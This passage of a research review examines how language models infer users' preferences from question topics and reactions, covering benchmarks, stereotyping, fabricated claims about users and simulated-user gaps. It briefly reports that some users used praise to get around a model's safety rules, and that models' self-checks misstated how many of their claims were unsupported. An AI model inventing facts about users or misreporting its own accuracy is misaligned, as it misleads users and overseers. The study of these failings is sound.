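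The most direct method is to ask the model what the user likes and compare its answer with the hidden profile. This tests whether the model can infer preferences, separately from whether it follows them, but the judge has to decide what counts as a match. If the profile lists dovetail joinery and the model answers "hands-on hobbies", the answer is true but too vague to be much use.

### Precision, recall and F1

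When a model lists several preferences, it can make up ones the user doesn't have or miss ones the user does have. Precision is the share of the listed preferences that are correct, and recall is the share of the user's real preferences that appear in the list. F1 combines them into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a user has four interests: woodworking, cycling, baking and chess.

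| Model's list | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodworking | 1/1 = 100% | 1/4 = 25% | 40% |
| Woodworking, cycling, jazz | 2/3 = 67% | 2/4 = 50% | 57% |
| All four interests and six wrong ones | 4/10 = 40% | 4/4 = 100% | 57% |

The last two lists have the same F1, but an assistant that relied on the longer one would be wrong about the user six times instead of once. If a system stores its conclusions, precision may deserve more weight than F1 gives it.

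In *GISTBench*, Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues (2026) apply these measures to lists of interests. Their data come from a short-video platform and several sites for books, music and other media, not from dialogue. For the video platform, they built synthetic users by pooling the activity of at least ten real people with similar interests. A model reads a user's history and lists the user's interests, citing the videos that support each one.

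Fostiropoulos and colleagues check each inferred interest against the videos cited as evidence for it, because they have no hidden profile to compare the interests with. A judge first removes any cited video that isn't relevant. The interest passes if the user's activity on the remaining videos includes at least two deliberate actions such as likes or shares, three cases of extended watching, or one deliberate action and two cases of extended watching. It fails if the user skipped or disliked too many of those videos.

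Before scoring, the researchers sort the interests into 325 categories, so that a model gains nothing by listing basketball five times in different words. A separate measure penalizes vagueness. A judge sees one interest and 50 videos and has to pick out the videos that led to it, which is nearly impossible for an interest as broad as "entertainment".

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a precision of 82% and a recall of 44% on the synthetic users. All 11 models tested had higher precision than recall, so they missed more interests than they made up. But recall is relative here, because a user's full set of interests is defined as every category that at least one of the tested models found and supported. Adding a better model to the comparison could therefore lower the recall of all the others.

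An inference can pass the evidence check and still be wrong about the person. Fostiropoulos and colleagues also tested eight models on 593 real users who had reported their own interests. Qwen3-VL-235B found 66% of the reported interests, more than any other model, but only 25% of its categories passed the evidence check. The models' rankings on the test and the survey had a correlation of 0.67, which is reasonable agreement, though eight models is a small sample.

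### Telling topics from reactions

A model could score well on many tests by noticing what the user asks about, how the user reacts, or both. The score alone can't show which, because the same hidden preference produces both signals and they usually agree. For example, a simulated user who loves woodworking asks about woodworking and is pleased with the answers. Some tests contain little evidence of either kind.

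| Test | Evidence about the user | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| PrefEval | Direct statements, reactions to options, remarks in passing | Multiple choice; judge scores a later answer |
| RealPref | Direct statements, hints, experiences reported over several conversations | Multiple choice; true or false; judge scores a later answer |
| Tsaknakis and colleagues | Answers to the assistant's questions | Judge checks an answer after each exchange |
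| GISTBench | Likes, watch time and skips for videos on known subjects | Evidence check, with precision, recall and F1 |

PrefEval's choices between options require a model to infer preferences from the user's reactions. If the user asks for something to watch and turns down the documentaries, the topic of the request doesn't reveal the preference. But the topic doesn't suggest a wrong preference either, so the test can't show whether a model would rely on the topic or the reaction if they pointed to different preferences.

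In GISTBench, the content a user is shown can differ from the user's interests, because a platform may show someone many cooking videos that they skip. Among the interests that failed the evidence check, 23% of Qwen2.5-72B's involved too many negative reactions, compared with 2% of DeepSeek-R1's. Qwen2.5-72B thus seems more likely to infer an interest from content that the user rejected, but the two models differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

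**A crossed design** makes topics and reactions disagree on purpose. A simulated user asks about a subject either often or seldom, and receives the answers either warmly or coldly, which gives four kinds of conversation. After each one, the model estimates the user's interest in the subject from 0 to 1. The numbers here are an illustration, not a result:

| | Warm reactions | Cold reactions | Average |
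|---|---|---|---|
| Asks often | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Asks seldom | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.5 | |

The topic effect is the difference between asking often and asking rarely, averaged over both reactions (0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4). The reaction effect is the difference between warm and cold reactions, averaged over both frequencies (0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2). This model would infer that the student with the music assignment prefers jazz, because it gives 0.7 to a subject the user asks about often but reacts to coldly, and 0.5 to one the user asks about rarely but reacts to warmly.

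Whether this is a mistake depends on how informative the evidence is. The jazz and woodworking examples used a prior of 30% and likelihood ratios of 1.5 for each question, 4 for delight and 1/3 for a flat reply. Suppose "often" means three questions, "seldom" means one, and each conversation contains a single reaction. Bayes' rule gives 0.85 and 0.33 for the top row and 0.72 and 0.18 for the bottom row. The topic effect is 0.14 and the reaction effect is 0.54, so by this standard the model in the table relies far too much on topics. However, the ratios are made up, and a researcher would need to estimate real ones from people's conversations before relying on this standard.

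The four conversations should also contain the same number of user reactions, since a user who asks more questions normally has more chances to react. The assistant's answers should be equally good in all four, because a cold reply to a poor answer is weak evidence of how the user feels about the subject. Each subject should appear in all four conditions, in case the model expects people to like jazz more than tax law. Even then, effect sizes depend on the wording, since "thanks" is a weaker reaction than "this is wonderful".

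**Deletion** means removing one kind of evidence from an existing conversation and seeing how much the model's conclusion changes. To delete reactions, a researcher could cut the user's thanks and complaints and keep the questions. In a related design, Li and colleagues made preferences in *HorizonBench* more or less explicit by rewriting only the turns that express them and the assistant's replies to those turns. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares answers that a model revised using the user's feedback with answers it revised using only the rest of the conversation. The paper aims to improve answers, but the same comparison would work for inferred preferences.

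Deleting topics or reactions can give misleading results when either one is enough to show a preference. If both show that the user likes woodworking, removing one changes little, and a researcher who deletes each in turn could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Some messages, such as "Great, and which saw should I buy?", contain both a reaction and a topic and are hard to separate. Deletion also makes the conversation shorter and sometimes odd, so a fair comparison needs a version with the same amount of irrelevant text removed.

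**Swapping** keeps all the user's reactions but attaches them to different topics. In the student's case, the delight would follow the answers about jazz, and "ok, next" would follow the answer about dovetail joints. If the model concludes that the student likes jazz best in both versions, it is relying on topics. If its conclusion changes from woodworking to jazz, it is using the reactions. The swapped conversation has as many warm words as the original, so the user's general cheerfulness can't explain a change.

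Reactions moved to a new place in a conversation have to make sense there. For example, praise for a tip about chisels can't follow an explanation of bebop. Swapping reactions between two people's conversations adds another problem, because some people praise answers far more readily than others.

### Simulated users and real people

All these designs are easiest to carry out with simulated users, which may reveal their preferences more plainly than people do. Tsaknakis and colleagues showed how much a score can depend on what the simulated user is allowed to say. Their users normally only answered questions. In a variant where the user could also comment on a draft summary and ask for changes, GPT-4o-mini's success rate on patent summaries rose from 64% to 100%.

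Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 user simulators. The simulators were more cooperative, gave more of their information at the start, and seldom showed frustration. When the assistant made an error, the simulators tended to change course quietly, whereas people pushed back. On a scale of 0 to 100 for resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76, while one group of people, compared with another, scored 93. More capable models weren't reliably better simulators. The participants were acting out a scenario, so the simulators may differ even more from customers with real problems.

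Simulators also differ from people in the subjects they raise. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four models, and had GPT-4o play each person in the same experiment. Overall, the simulated users ranked the models in roughly the same order as the people did. But they were poor at reproducing any one person's judgments, talked about different topics and gave feedback differently. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap in behavior between real users and 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks.

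Tests with simulated users probably overstate how well models learn from users' reactions. Jin and colleagues found that people's messages convey little of what they privately think of an answer. If a simulated user comments clearly on every answer, a model may show a large reaction effect in a crossed design and still learn little from real users who type "ok" or move on. Taking the reactions from real conversations would make the test harder and more informative. Tests can also understate what models learn, because a simulated user who volunteers nothing reveals less than many people would.

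Researchers have checked parts of these tests with people. In a blind comparison, human evaluators found RealPref's preferences and conversations more plausible than PrefEval's in 69% of pairs and less plausible in 13%, though Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they had newer models to write RealPref's. This shows that the dialogues look believable, but it doesn't show that real users behave that way. The survey in GISTBench is a stronger check because it compares a model's inferences with what real people say they like, but those inferences are based on likes and skips rather than conversation.

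A comparable check for dialogue would need real conversations in which the users also report their preferences. The PRISM dataset, which Kirk and colleagues built on, provides much of this: its 1,500 participants described how they wanted an AI to behave, then chatted with several models and rated the answers. The ratings record what people thought of an answer even when their next message doesn't show it. But because the descriptions are mostly about the assistant's behavior, they would be more useful for testing inferences about style than about interests such as jazz or woodworking.

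## What models infer from the topics of questions

When a user asks about jazz, a model can infer preferences the user never stated. It associates the question with jazz fans and then assumes that the user likes what jazz fans typically like, such as vinyl records and small clubs. A student who asked only because of a music assignment might then be offered a record player as a gift suggestion.

People tend to ask more about subjects they like, so it is reasonable to start by inferring preferences from the topics of their questions. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) examined the questions of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. One user's questions fell into four groups and were mostly about history, government and civilizations, while another's covered more than 20 topics. Topics can therefore help a model learn about a user, though some of these differences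 probably come from people's jobs and courses rather than their tastes.

Inferring preferences from a question's topic goes wrong when the model ignores why the user asked. In one conversation from Jin and colleagues, a user asked for help preparing for a trip. The trip was for a conference, and the user's private note showed that they were anxious and had little experience of traveling abroad. A model might have inferred from the topic that the user loved travel, when the opposite could have been true.

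The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that infers shoppers' interests. One of its criteria is that an interest must reflect what the user wants rather than what they have to do. In the report's example of a misleading topic, someone who buys merchandise from *The Prince of Tennis*, an anime series, probably likes the anime rather than tennis.

The inference also goes wrong when the model adds a stereotype. Even if the student does love jazz, that is little reason to think they collect records.

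### From a topic to a kind of person

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested whether the things a user mentions lead models to make assumptions about who the user is. It used 14,000 conversations built from templates, in which a simulated user asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits. In some, the user mentioned only things stereotypically linked to one group, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men. In others, the user mentioned neutral things, such as bread and water.

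The researchers tested three small instruct models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. When the user asked directly, for example "What is my race?", the models almost never named the stereotyped group. But after six rounds of stereotypically Asian items, a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations) classified Gemma's user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the items were neutral. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and 0%.

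These figures are shares of conversations, so they don't measure how confident the models were. Some shift would be reasonable if the groups differ in what they eat or drink, but many people from other backgrounds also like miso soup. The assumption sometimes affected the answers too. When a user who had mentioned stereotypically Asian things asked for a story about a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Asking a model what it has inferred about a user is therefore not a reliable check.

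Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what the user had said. In some conversations, the user stated their gender or race and then mentioned things associated with another group. A hobby, for example, should hardly change an inference about a gender the user has stated. Yet for several combinations of groups, the probe assigned Gemma's user to the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and to the stated group only 24% to 39% of the time. Llama was more robust, but the probe still assigned the wrong gender in up to 39% of its conversations.

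### PersonaMem-v2

A wrong assumption about who the user is matters here mainly if it leads to wrong conclusions about what they like. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that can be used to compare users who fit a stereotype with users who don't.

The test has 1,000 invented users with over 20,000 preferences in total. GPT-5 wrote all the material. To sort preferences by stereotype, the researchers had GPT-5 invent a preference for a user, then showed it the preference alone and asked what kind of person would have it. The preference counted as stereotypical if the guess resembled the user, and anti-stereotypical if the guess was the user's opposite. The test also includes neutral preferences and others related to health and therapy.

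Each preference appears in a conversation of two to six turns, usually as a detail in some other task. For example, a user might ask for help with an email that mentions where they like to eat. Jiang and colleagues joined these conversations into histories of up to 32,000 tokens, then made 128,000-token versions by adding unrelated chats about mathematics and debugging.

At the end of the history, the user makes a new request. The model either chooses among four plausible answers, only one of which suits this user, or writes its own answer, which three other models judge. Automatic filters removed questions that a model could answer without the history, as well as other faulty questions. Only about 30% passed, and the final test has 5,000 questions.

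Jiang and colleagues tested six OpenAI models: three versions of GPT-5 (Chat, mini and nano), GPT-4.1 and its mini version, and o4-mini. GPT-5-Chat was right 45.6% of the time on multiple choice, where random guessing would score 25%, and 46.2% of the time when it wrote its own answers. The averages across all six models varied with the type of preference:

| Type of preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|
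| Fits a stereotype | 48.9% |
| Neutral | 41.6% |
| Goes against a stereotype | 33.0% |
| Stays the same over time | 40.1% |
| Changes over time | 35.4% |
| The user's own | 42.1% |
| Another person's, which the model must tell apart from the user's | 17.5% |

The models did 16 points better when the user fit a stereotype than when the user went against one. This suggests that they gave too much weight to what similar people usually like and too little to what the user had revealed. With little evidence, even an ideal observer would do better with typical users, because its prior would favor them. But here the history contains evidence of each preference, which should largely override the prior.

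PersonaMem-v2 shows that models rely on stereotypes when they infer preferences. It doesn't show how much of this reliance starts with the topic of a question, because much of the evidence consists of details inside a task.

The models scored lowest, at 17.5%, when the preference belonged to someone other than the user. People often paste in messages that others wrote, or ask on another person's behalf, as with the birthday gift for a sister. The score is below the 25% expected from guessing on multiple choice, which suggests that the models often mistook the other person's preference for the user's. The score varied by about 12 points either way, so the exact figure is uncertain.

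Shortening the history from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens didn't significantly improve accuracy. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models struggle mainly with interpreting the evidence, not with handling a long text. That is plausible, but the shortening removed only mathematics and debugging, which are easy to ignore. The shorter history still contained many personal details, so a model could still pick the wrong one. In RealPref, too, much of the difficulty seemed to be finding or using the right passage.

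The best models on PersonaMem-v2 included GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, both reasoning models. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning helps. But these models differ from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat in other ways too, so the comparison can't show how much reasoning contributed.

Training helped considerably. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, on 18,000 similar questions about other invented users. They trained it first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning, in which it reasoned before each answer and received a reward if the answer suited the user. It scored 53.8% on multiple choice and 56.0% on written answers, about 8 and 10 points above GPT-5-Chat.

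In another version, the model read the history in pieces and kept notes of at most 2,048 tokens, then answered from the notes alone. It had to decide what to write down before it knew what the user would ask. This version scored higher still, with 55.2% on multiple choice and 60.7% on written answers, perhaps because writing the notes forced the model to draw conclusions about the user.

The same process generated the training and test questions, so the trained models may partly have learned how GPT-5 tends to hide a preference in a conversation. The overall scores also don't show whether the models relied less on stereotypes after training.

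### What models add to three facts

A multiple-choice test limits how much a model can make up. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) gave models more freedom. The researchers invented 150 users, each with a profile of 15 attributes, and told the models only three facts about each. For example, one user is a software engineer in Seattle who went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over their coffee.

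Twelve models then carried out six tasks for each user, such as suggesting a birthday gift or describing the user's home. Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't one of the 12, picked out all 143,616 claims about the users and sorted them into four categories. On a sample of 400 claims, a human who couldn't see its labels agreed with it 90% of the time.

| Category | Example | Average share |
|---|---|---|
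| Grounded: restates what the user said | The user who went climbing and loved it enjoys rock climbing | 25.9% |
| Reasonable: goes one common-sense step further | A user still watching anime at 4 a.m. may be a night owl | 32.5% |
| Stereotyped: relies on what a group is supposedly like | A software engineer's apartment is modern and functional | 10.5% |
| Fabricated: has no basis in the facts | The climber with a cat wants a partner who shares their passion for adventure | 31.1% |

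On average, 42% of the claims were stereotyped or fabricated. The rate ranged from 35% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 49% (Qwen3-8B). These claims counted as unsupported even if they happened to match the hidden profile, because the model had no evidence for them.

Fabrication was three times as common as stereotyping, so stereotypes explain only part of what models make up about users. The task explains much of the rest. A letter of recommendation has to mention achievements, but the three facts included none, so the models invented some. In these letters, 40% of claims were fabricated and 8% were stereotyped. Stereotypes were most common in descriptions of the user's home, at 20%, because the user's occupation was often the only clue. Birthday gift suggestions had the lowest share of unsupported claims, at 27%, because a model could suggest something for a hobby the user had mentioned.

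Several of the tasks practically ask models to invent details, so these figures don't show that 42% of what an assistant assumes in an ordinary chat is unfounded. When Sun and colleagues asked the same models to list what they could infer from the three facts and explain each item, the judge found only 1% to 5% of the items incorrect. Models seem to be much more careful when they are asked to make inferences than when they make them in the course of writing something else.

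The models also made up more about users whose three facts fit a stereotype. The unsupported share was 45% for these users and 37% for users who defied a stereotype, such as a kindergarten teacher who knits and deadlifts 500 pounds. All 12 models showed this difference, probably because facts that don't fit a familiar type give the model no ready-made assumptions to add.

Sun and colleagues also had each model check its own answers using the same four categories. Qwen3-8B labelled 13% of its claims unsupported, the lowest share of any model, but the independent judge's figure for it was 49%, the highest. Kimi K2.5 labelled 58% of its claims unsupported, and the judge's figure was 43%. Across the models, the self-assessed and judged shares had a rank correlation of −0.60, so models that labelled fewer of their own claims unsupported tended to have more unsupported claims according to the judge.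 With only 12 models this is uncertain, and the confidence interval (−0.90 to 0.06) just includes zero.

This is probably because models differ in how strictly they label. A lenient model calls nearly everything reasonable, so its low count reflects its standards rather than its accuracy. Each model's own standard stays roughly constant, and the checks were more useful for comparing answers from the same model. For nine of the 12 models, when the judge placed one answer in the worse half and another in the better half, the model's own check ranked the pair correctly at least 75% of the time. A developer could therefore use a model's self-check to find its weakest answers, but not to decide which of two models makes up less.

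In a small pilot with two invented users, the researchers had models store their inferences over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's notes grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125. Some growth was inevitable, because the prompt told the models to keep earlier notes unless a new message contradicted them. But the researchers found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because the user had contradicted it. For one user, GPT-5.5 inferred an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept it after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

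### Inferred political views

A model can infer a whole type of person from a few political opinions. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) set up ChatGPT accounts for two invented users. One held views typical of Republican voters in the United States on gun rights, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, and the other held the opposite views. Neither mentioned a party. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, received the views either through custom instructions, where users describe themselves, or through its memory of earlier chats. The researchers then asked eight questions on other subjects and compared the answers with those for a user with no stated views.

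The answers often made similar points but differed in emphasis. The Republican user's answers referred more to the economy and local action, while the Democratic user's referred more to democracy and global problems. When the Republican user with custom instructions asked for three ways to improve the world, ChatGPT suggested church programs and secure borders, though the user had said nothing about religion or immigration. Many people who hold the four stated views would welcome these suggestions, but someone can oppose gun control and still want more immigration.

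The personas made no clear difference to which news stories or scientific developments ChatGPT selected. It is also unclear how much of the remaining difference came from the personas, because ChatGPT's answers vary between attempts and the researchers asked most questions only once per setup. The answers to the two versions of the Republican user had no more words in common (0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1) than the answers to the Republican and Democratic users (0.24). The evidence for political tailoring is therefore mainly the researchers' own reading of the answers, which is convincing for suggestions such as border security but less so for small differences in wording.

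The users in this study stated opinions, which are much stronger evidence of political views than the topic of a question. Someone who asks how gun licensing works may be a gun owner, a campaigner for gun control or a student writing an essay.

### How users judge inferences from their own histories

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) studied real users, who, unlike invented ones, can object to a wrong inference. The researchers built a tool that draws conclusions from a person's exported ChatGPT history, and had 18 regular users rate 215 conclusions about themselves. Each participant chose about half of the conclusions they rated, and the tool added others that it classified as especially sensitive.

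The participants rated 77% of the conclusions as accurate. Their average comfort with them was 4.0 out of 5, and they reported more curiosity than distress. However, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, when a conclusion was both intrusive and surprising. Participants also saw little use in the system knowing 23 of the 166 conclusions they rated as accurate.

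Many of the mistakes happened because the tool ignored why something was in the chat. It inferred that one participant was interested in acting, when they had only been brainstorming for a course. When another participant pasted in a job description, the tool treated its details as facts about that person. It also treated a single request as a lasting habit, and the participant who made it wanted to be able to reply, "I only asked you one time." In other cases, it mistook class assignments for ongoing research interests, or drew conclusions from what someone else had typed on a shared account.

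Even so, participants minded inferred interests less than other inferences. Their comfort with the AI company using an inferred interest averaged 4.2, compared with 3.1 for inferences about their relationships. Their comfort with advertisers using an inferred interest averaged 2.9.

The 77% figure is encouraging but hard to generalize. There were few participants, they were familiar with AI, and they had picked many of the conclusions themselves. The conclusions covered personality, relationships and goals as well as interests. They also came from the researchers' tool, so ChatGPT's own inferences might be better or worse.

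### When to trust topics

Despite these problems, an assistant should consider topics. Every request has one, including the first, so the topic may be the only evidence available for a new user. Users can react only after the assistant has answered, and their reactions often reveal little.

Inferring people's interests from topics can also work most of the time, at least when people choose the topics freely. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to describe people's interests from the titles of videos they had watched on a large video platform. In a survey of thousands of US users, over 80% said the description closely matched the topic of the videos, and 71% were strongly interested in seeing more on it. So even with videos, a model can identify the topic correctly and still overestimate the person's interest. The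 problem is probably worse with chatbots, because people watch most videos for pleasure but ask many questions because they have to.

Repeated questions about a topic are better evidence of an interest, but only if they come from separate occasions. Wang and colleagues found that a common error was inferring an interest from sporadic activity. *CLEAR* (2026), a recommendation system that describes interests in words, discards an inferred interest unless enough of the user's past activity supports it. Interests the user has declared don't need this support. A system that simply counts questions could still infer an interest in jazz from the jazz assignment, because it produced three questions. One question about jazz in each of three months would be much stronger evidence, since a single assignment is unlikely to explain all three.

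A specific question is stronger evidence of interest than a basic one. Almost anyone might ask what bebop is, but few people without an interest in jazz would ask which pressing of a 1959 album sounds best. In terms of Bayes' rule, the album question has a much higher likelihood ratio for that interest. A stated reason such as "for my class" or "for my sister" can weaken the evidence just as much, because it explains why someone without the interest would ask.

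How much evidence an assistant needs also depends on how it will use the conclusion. Using jazz as an example in the next answer does little harm if the guess is wrong, but a stored note that the user loves jazz can affect answers for months. Sun and colleagues recommend labeling stored information as stated by the user, inferred from particular evidence, or generated without evidence. For the student, an accurate note would be "asked about jazz history for a music assignment", which records the reason for asking. A later model can still infer that the student likes jazz if better evidence turns up.

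## What models infer from reactions to their answers

Reactions are more direct evidence of a preference than topics are, but nearly every kind of reaction has other possible explanations.

### Kinds of reaction

| Reaction | Example | Lasting preference it could reveal | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | "This is brilliant" | Likes woodworking, or likes step-by-step explanations | Politeness, or relief that the task is done |
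| Correction | "No, I meant with hand tools" | Prefers hand tools to machines | The assistant misread the request |
| Rephrasing | "What is modal jazz, in plain words?" | Prefers simple language | The first answer was wrong or confusing |
| Request for more | "Which saw should I use?" | Is interested in woodworking | The answer left out something necessary |
| Change of subject | "Ok, next. Why did musicians leave New Orleans?" | Has little interest in modal jazz | The answer was complete |
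| Silence | The user closes the chat | Dislikes this kind of answer | The task is finished, or the doorbell rang |

Nearly everyone dislikes wrong answers, so a user who complains about one reveals very little about their tastes. They reveal more by complaining that a correct answer is too long, because people differ in how much detail they want.

Some complaints apply only to the request at hand. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a YES or NO answer. The assistant replies, "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The assistant broke an instruction, but the complaint is weak evidence that this user likes one-word answers in general.

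Follow-up questions are ambiguous too. *UPSHIFT* (2026) points out that a user may ask one to move the task forward rather than to get a better answer, so a stable preference may show only across many reactions.

One precaution is to ignore unclear reactions. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a paper on a small model that learns from its users' feedback, has a model first decide whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Unclear reactions include sarcasm, hedging, silence, thanks for the effort, settling for an answer, and moving on. Only clear verdicts get a score, from 0 for a wrong answer to 100 for an exactly right one.

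In an earlier paper, *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million user messages to BlenderBot, a chatbot from Meta, to test several rough signs of a good answer, including whether the user replied at all. For each sign, they trained a classifier to predict it, then had the chatbot write 20 candidate answers and send the one the classifier scored highest.

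Human raters didn't rate answers higher when they were chosen for being likely to get any reply, and the share of controversial answers rose from 17% to 24.5%. Choosing answers likely to get a joyful reply of at least five words worked better. Raters preferred these to the original chatbot's answers by 9.5 percentage points, and only 8.5% were controversial. The content of users' replies was therefore more informative than whether they replied, at least in casual conversation.

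### Feedback in real chat logs

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for reactions in two large collections of real conversations. WildChat comes from people who used GPT models for free in exchange for sharing their chats. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, where people mostly test and compare models.

The researchers hand-labeled the user messages in 109 conversations. Praise counted as positive feedback. Negative feedback included rephrasing a request, pointing out a mistake (with or without a correction) and asking for information the answer should have contained.

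By this definition, feedback is common. In LMSYS, 43 of 74 users gave feedback in their second message, and in WildChat, 30 of 34 did. Most of the feedback was negative, and praise was rare.

Jin and colleagues found a very different pattern in *ThoughtTrace*, where GPT-5.4 classified only 2.9% of user messages as revisions or new attempts at an earlier task, and 57% as extensions of it. Part of the difference must come from the definitions. Liu and colleagues count a request for missing details as negative feedback, while Jin and colleagues would probably call many such requests extensions. The assistants in *ThoughtTrace* were also much newer and may have given users less to correct.

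Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to detect user feedback in more conversations than they could read. When the model had to check every message in a conversation, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. Human annotators agreed with one another fairly well (0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so people could recognize much of the feedback that this small and now dated model missed.

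Liu and colleagues also found that refusals explained little of the feedback, since they made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common before praise as before complaints. In LMSYS, vague or poorly written requests were somewhat more likely to lead to complaints. The researchers conclude that most negative feedback comes from unsatisfactory answers.

Praise was a less reliable sign of what users prefer. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and users often praised a model for answering something it should have refused. Some users in LMSYS used praise as a tactic to get around a model's safety rules, so a model that treated their praise as a preference would be mistaken.

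The researchers then tested whether complaints could help train better models. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or from scratch, and trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 rewritten answers of each kind. On MT-Bench, a test with short questions, including the complaint raised scores in three of four comparisons, in one case lifting Vicuna-7B from 6.4 to 6.9 out of 10. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and more detailed, it lowered scores in all four, and Mistral-7B's score fell from 52 to 32 when the complaints came from WildChat.

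Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unspoken wishes, which is harmful when the request already states everything the user wants. Another likely reason for the harm is that one person's complaint often doesn't apply to anyone else.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* used Gemini 3 Flash to estimate how often real feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model classified 48% of the feedback this way, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. In one case where the feedback was classified as not applying to everyone, a user asked for a pasta recipe and later said that it should be vegan.

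The researchers discarded the personal feedback because they wanted to improve answers for everyone. That feedback is more useful than the rest for inferring a user's preferences, but it may not reflect what the user personally prefers. The user who wanted a vegan recipe, for example, may have been cooking for a guest.

### What users think and what they show

Models were poor at guessing what users privately noted about the answers in *ThoughtTrace*, which covers 2,155 conversations. On a five-point scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 2.87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 2.40 and GPT-5.4 scored 2.36. Jin and colleagues don't report separate scores for guesses made without the user's next message, so we can't tell from their results how much that message helped.

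In one typical error, a user asked for a quick meal to prepare before the gym, and the assistant suggested a bowl with microwave rice. The user replied, "I don't currently have a microwave. Any other suggestions?" GPT-5.4 guessed that the user was partly dissatisfied, but in their note the user was delighted and praised the detail, organization and nutritional figures.

Gemini made the opposite mistake with a user who had asked for a three-day workout plan. The assistant added advice on nutrition, supplements and cardio, and the user then asked for a five-day diet. Gemini guessed that the user was satisfied, but the user complained in the note that they had asked only for the workout plan.

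Both models inferred the user's feelings from the next request. But a user without a microwave has a practical problem and may still have liked the answer. A user who asks for a diet plan may still be annoyed that the previous answer included diet tips. That annoyance is a better clue than the request to a lasting preference, in this case for answers that keep to the question.

Most private reactions were positive. GPT-5.4 classified 72% as full approval and 3% as approval with a small request. The rest were complaints about irrelevant content (12%), presentation (6%) and answers that covered too much or too little (6%). A model that always predicted approval would be right about three times in four, but it would miss every complaint.

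A user's not complaining is only weak evidence that they approve. The messages contained 45% as many complaints as the notes did. If all of those complaints came from dissatisfied users, a user whose next message contains no complaint still has about a 15% chance of being dissatisfied, compared with 24% for users overall.

Some preferences never appear in the conversation. One participant who wanted to learn the piano thought the assistant used too many bullet points but didn't say so. Their next message accepted the assistant's advice that a month wasn't long enough and asked it to focus on jazz and classical music. A model could correctly infer an interest in jazz from the conversation, but it couldn't infer the dislike of bullet points.

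### How much a reaction adds to the rest of the dialogue

If a model can tell from its own answer that the user will be unhappy, the user's reaction adds little information. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested this on 107 English conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came directly after such an answer.

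The researchers gave models different parts of the conversation and had them pick out these messages. The score measures how well a model ranks these messages above the others. Random ranking would score 17.8% and perfect ranking 100%.

| What the model saw | GPT-5.1 | BERT-small |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's answer | 20.3% | 32.0% |
| The user's next message | 25.9% | 33.1% |
| Both | 19.9% | 33.0% |
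| The user's previous and next messages | 23.7% | 33.2% |

BERT-small, a small language model that the researchers trained on part of the data, did almost as well with the answer as with the user's reaction to it. GPT-5.1, which had no training on the task, did better with the reaction, but its score fell to near chance when it also saw the answer.

A possible reason is that GPT-5.1 mistook changes of subject for dissatisfaction. In one conversation, the assistant explained how to build a search function, and the user's next message was just a line of code, `displaySearchResults(results)`. GPT-5.1 wrongly judged the user dissatisfied only when it could see how little the message had in common with the explanation.

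Saito and colleagues also tried methods that look for unusual messages, and these sometimes worked better when they compared the user's next message with the previous one. One method scored 20.0% from the next message alone and 32.8% with the comparison. The comparison helped with a user who asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop and then wrote only "SHORTER". It failed with a user who asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then "5 more", because the two messages were so similar. That user had marked the answer in between as dissatisfying, which few readers would guess from "5 more".

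The comparison with the previous message didn't have the same advantage in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, though the researchers had only 6 to 26 conversations in each language. One Japanese user told the assistant that it had the wrong television program, but didn't mark its answer as dissatisfying. So even an outright correction doesn't always mean the user is dissatisfied.

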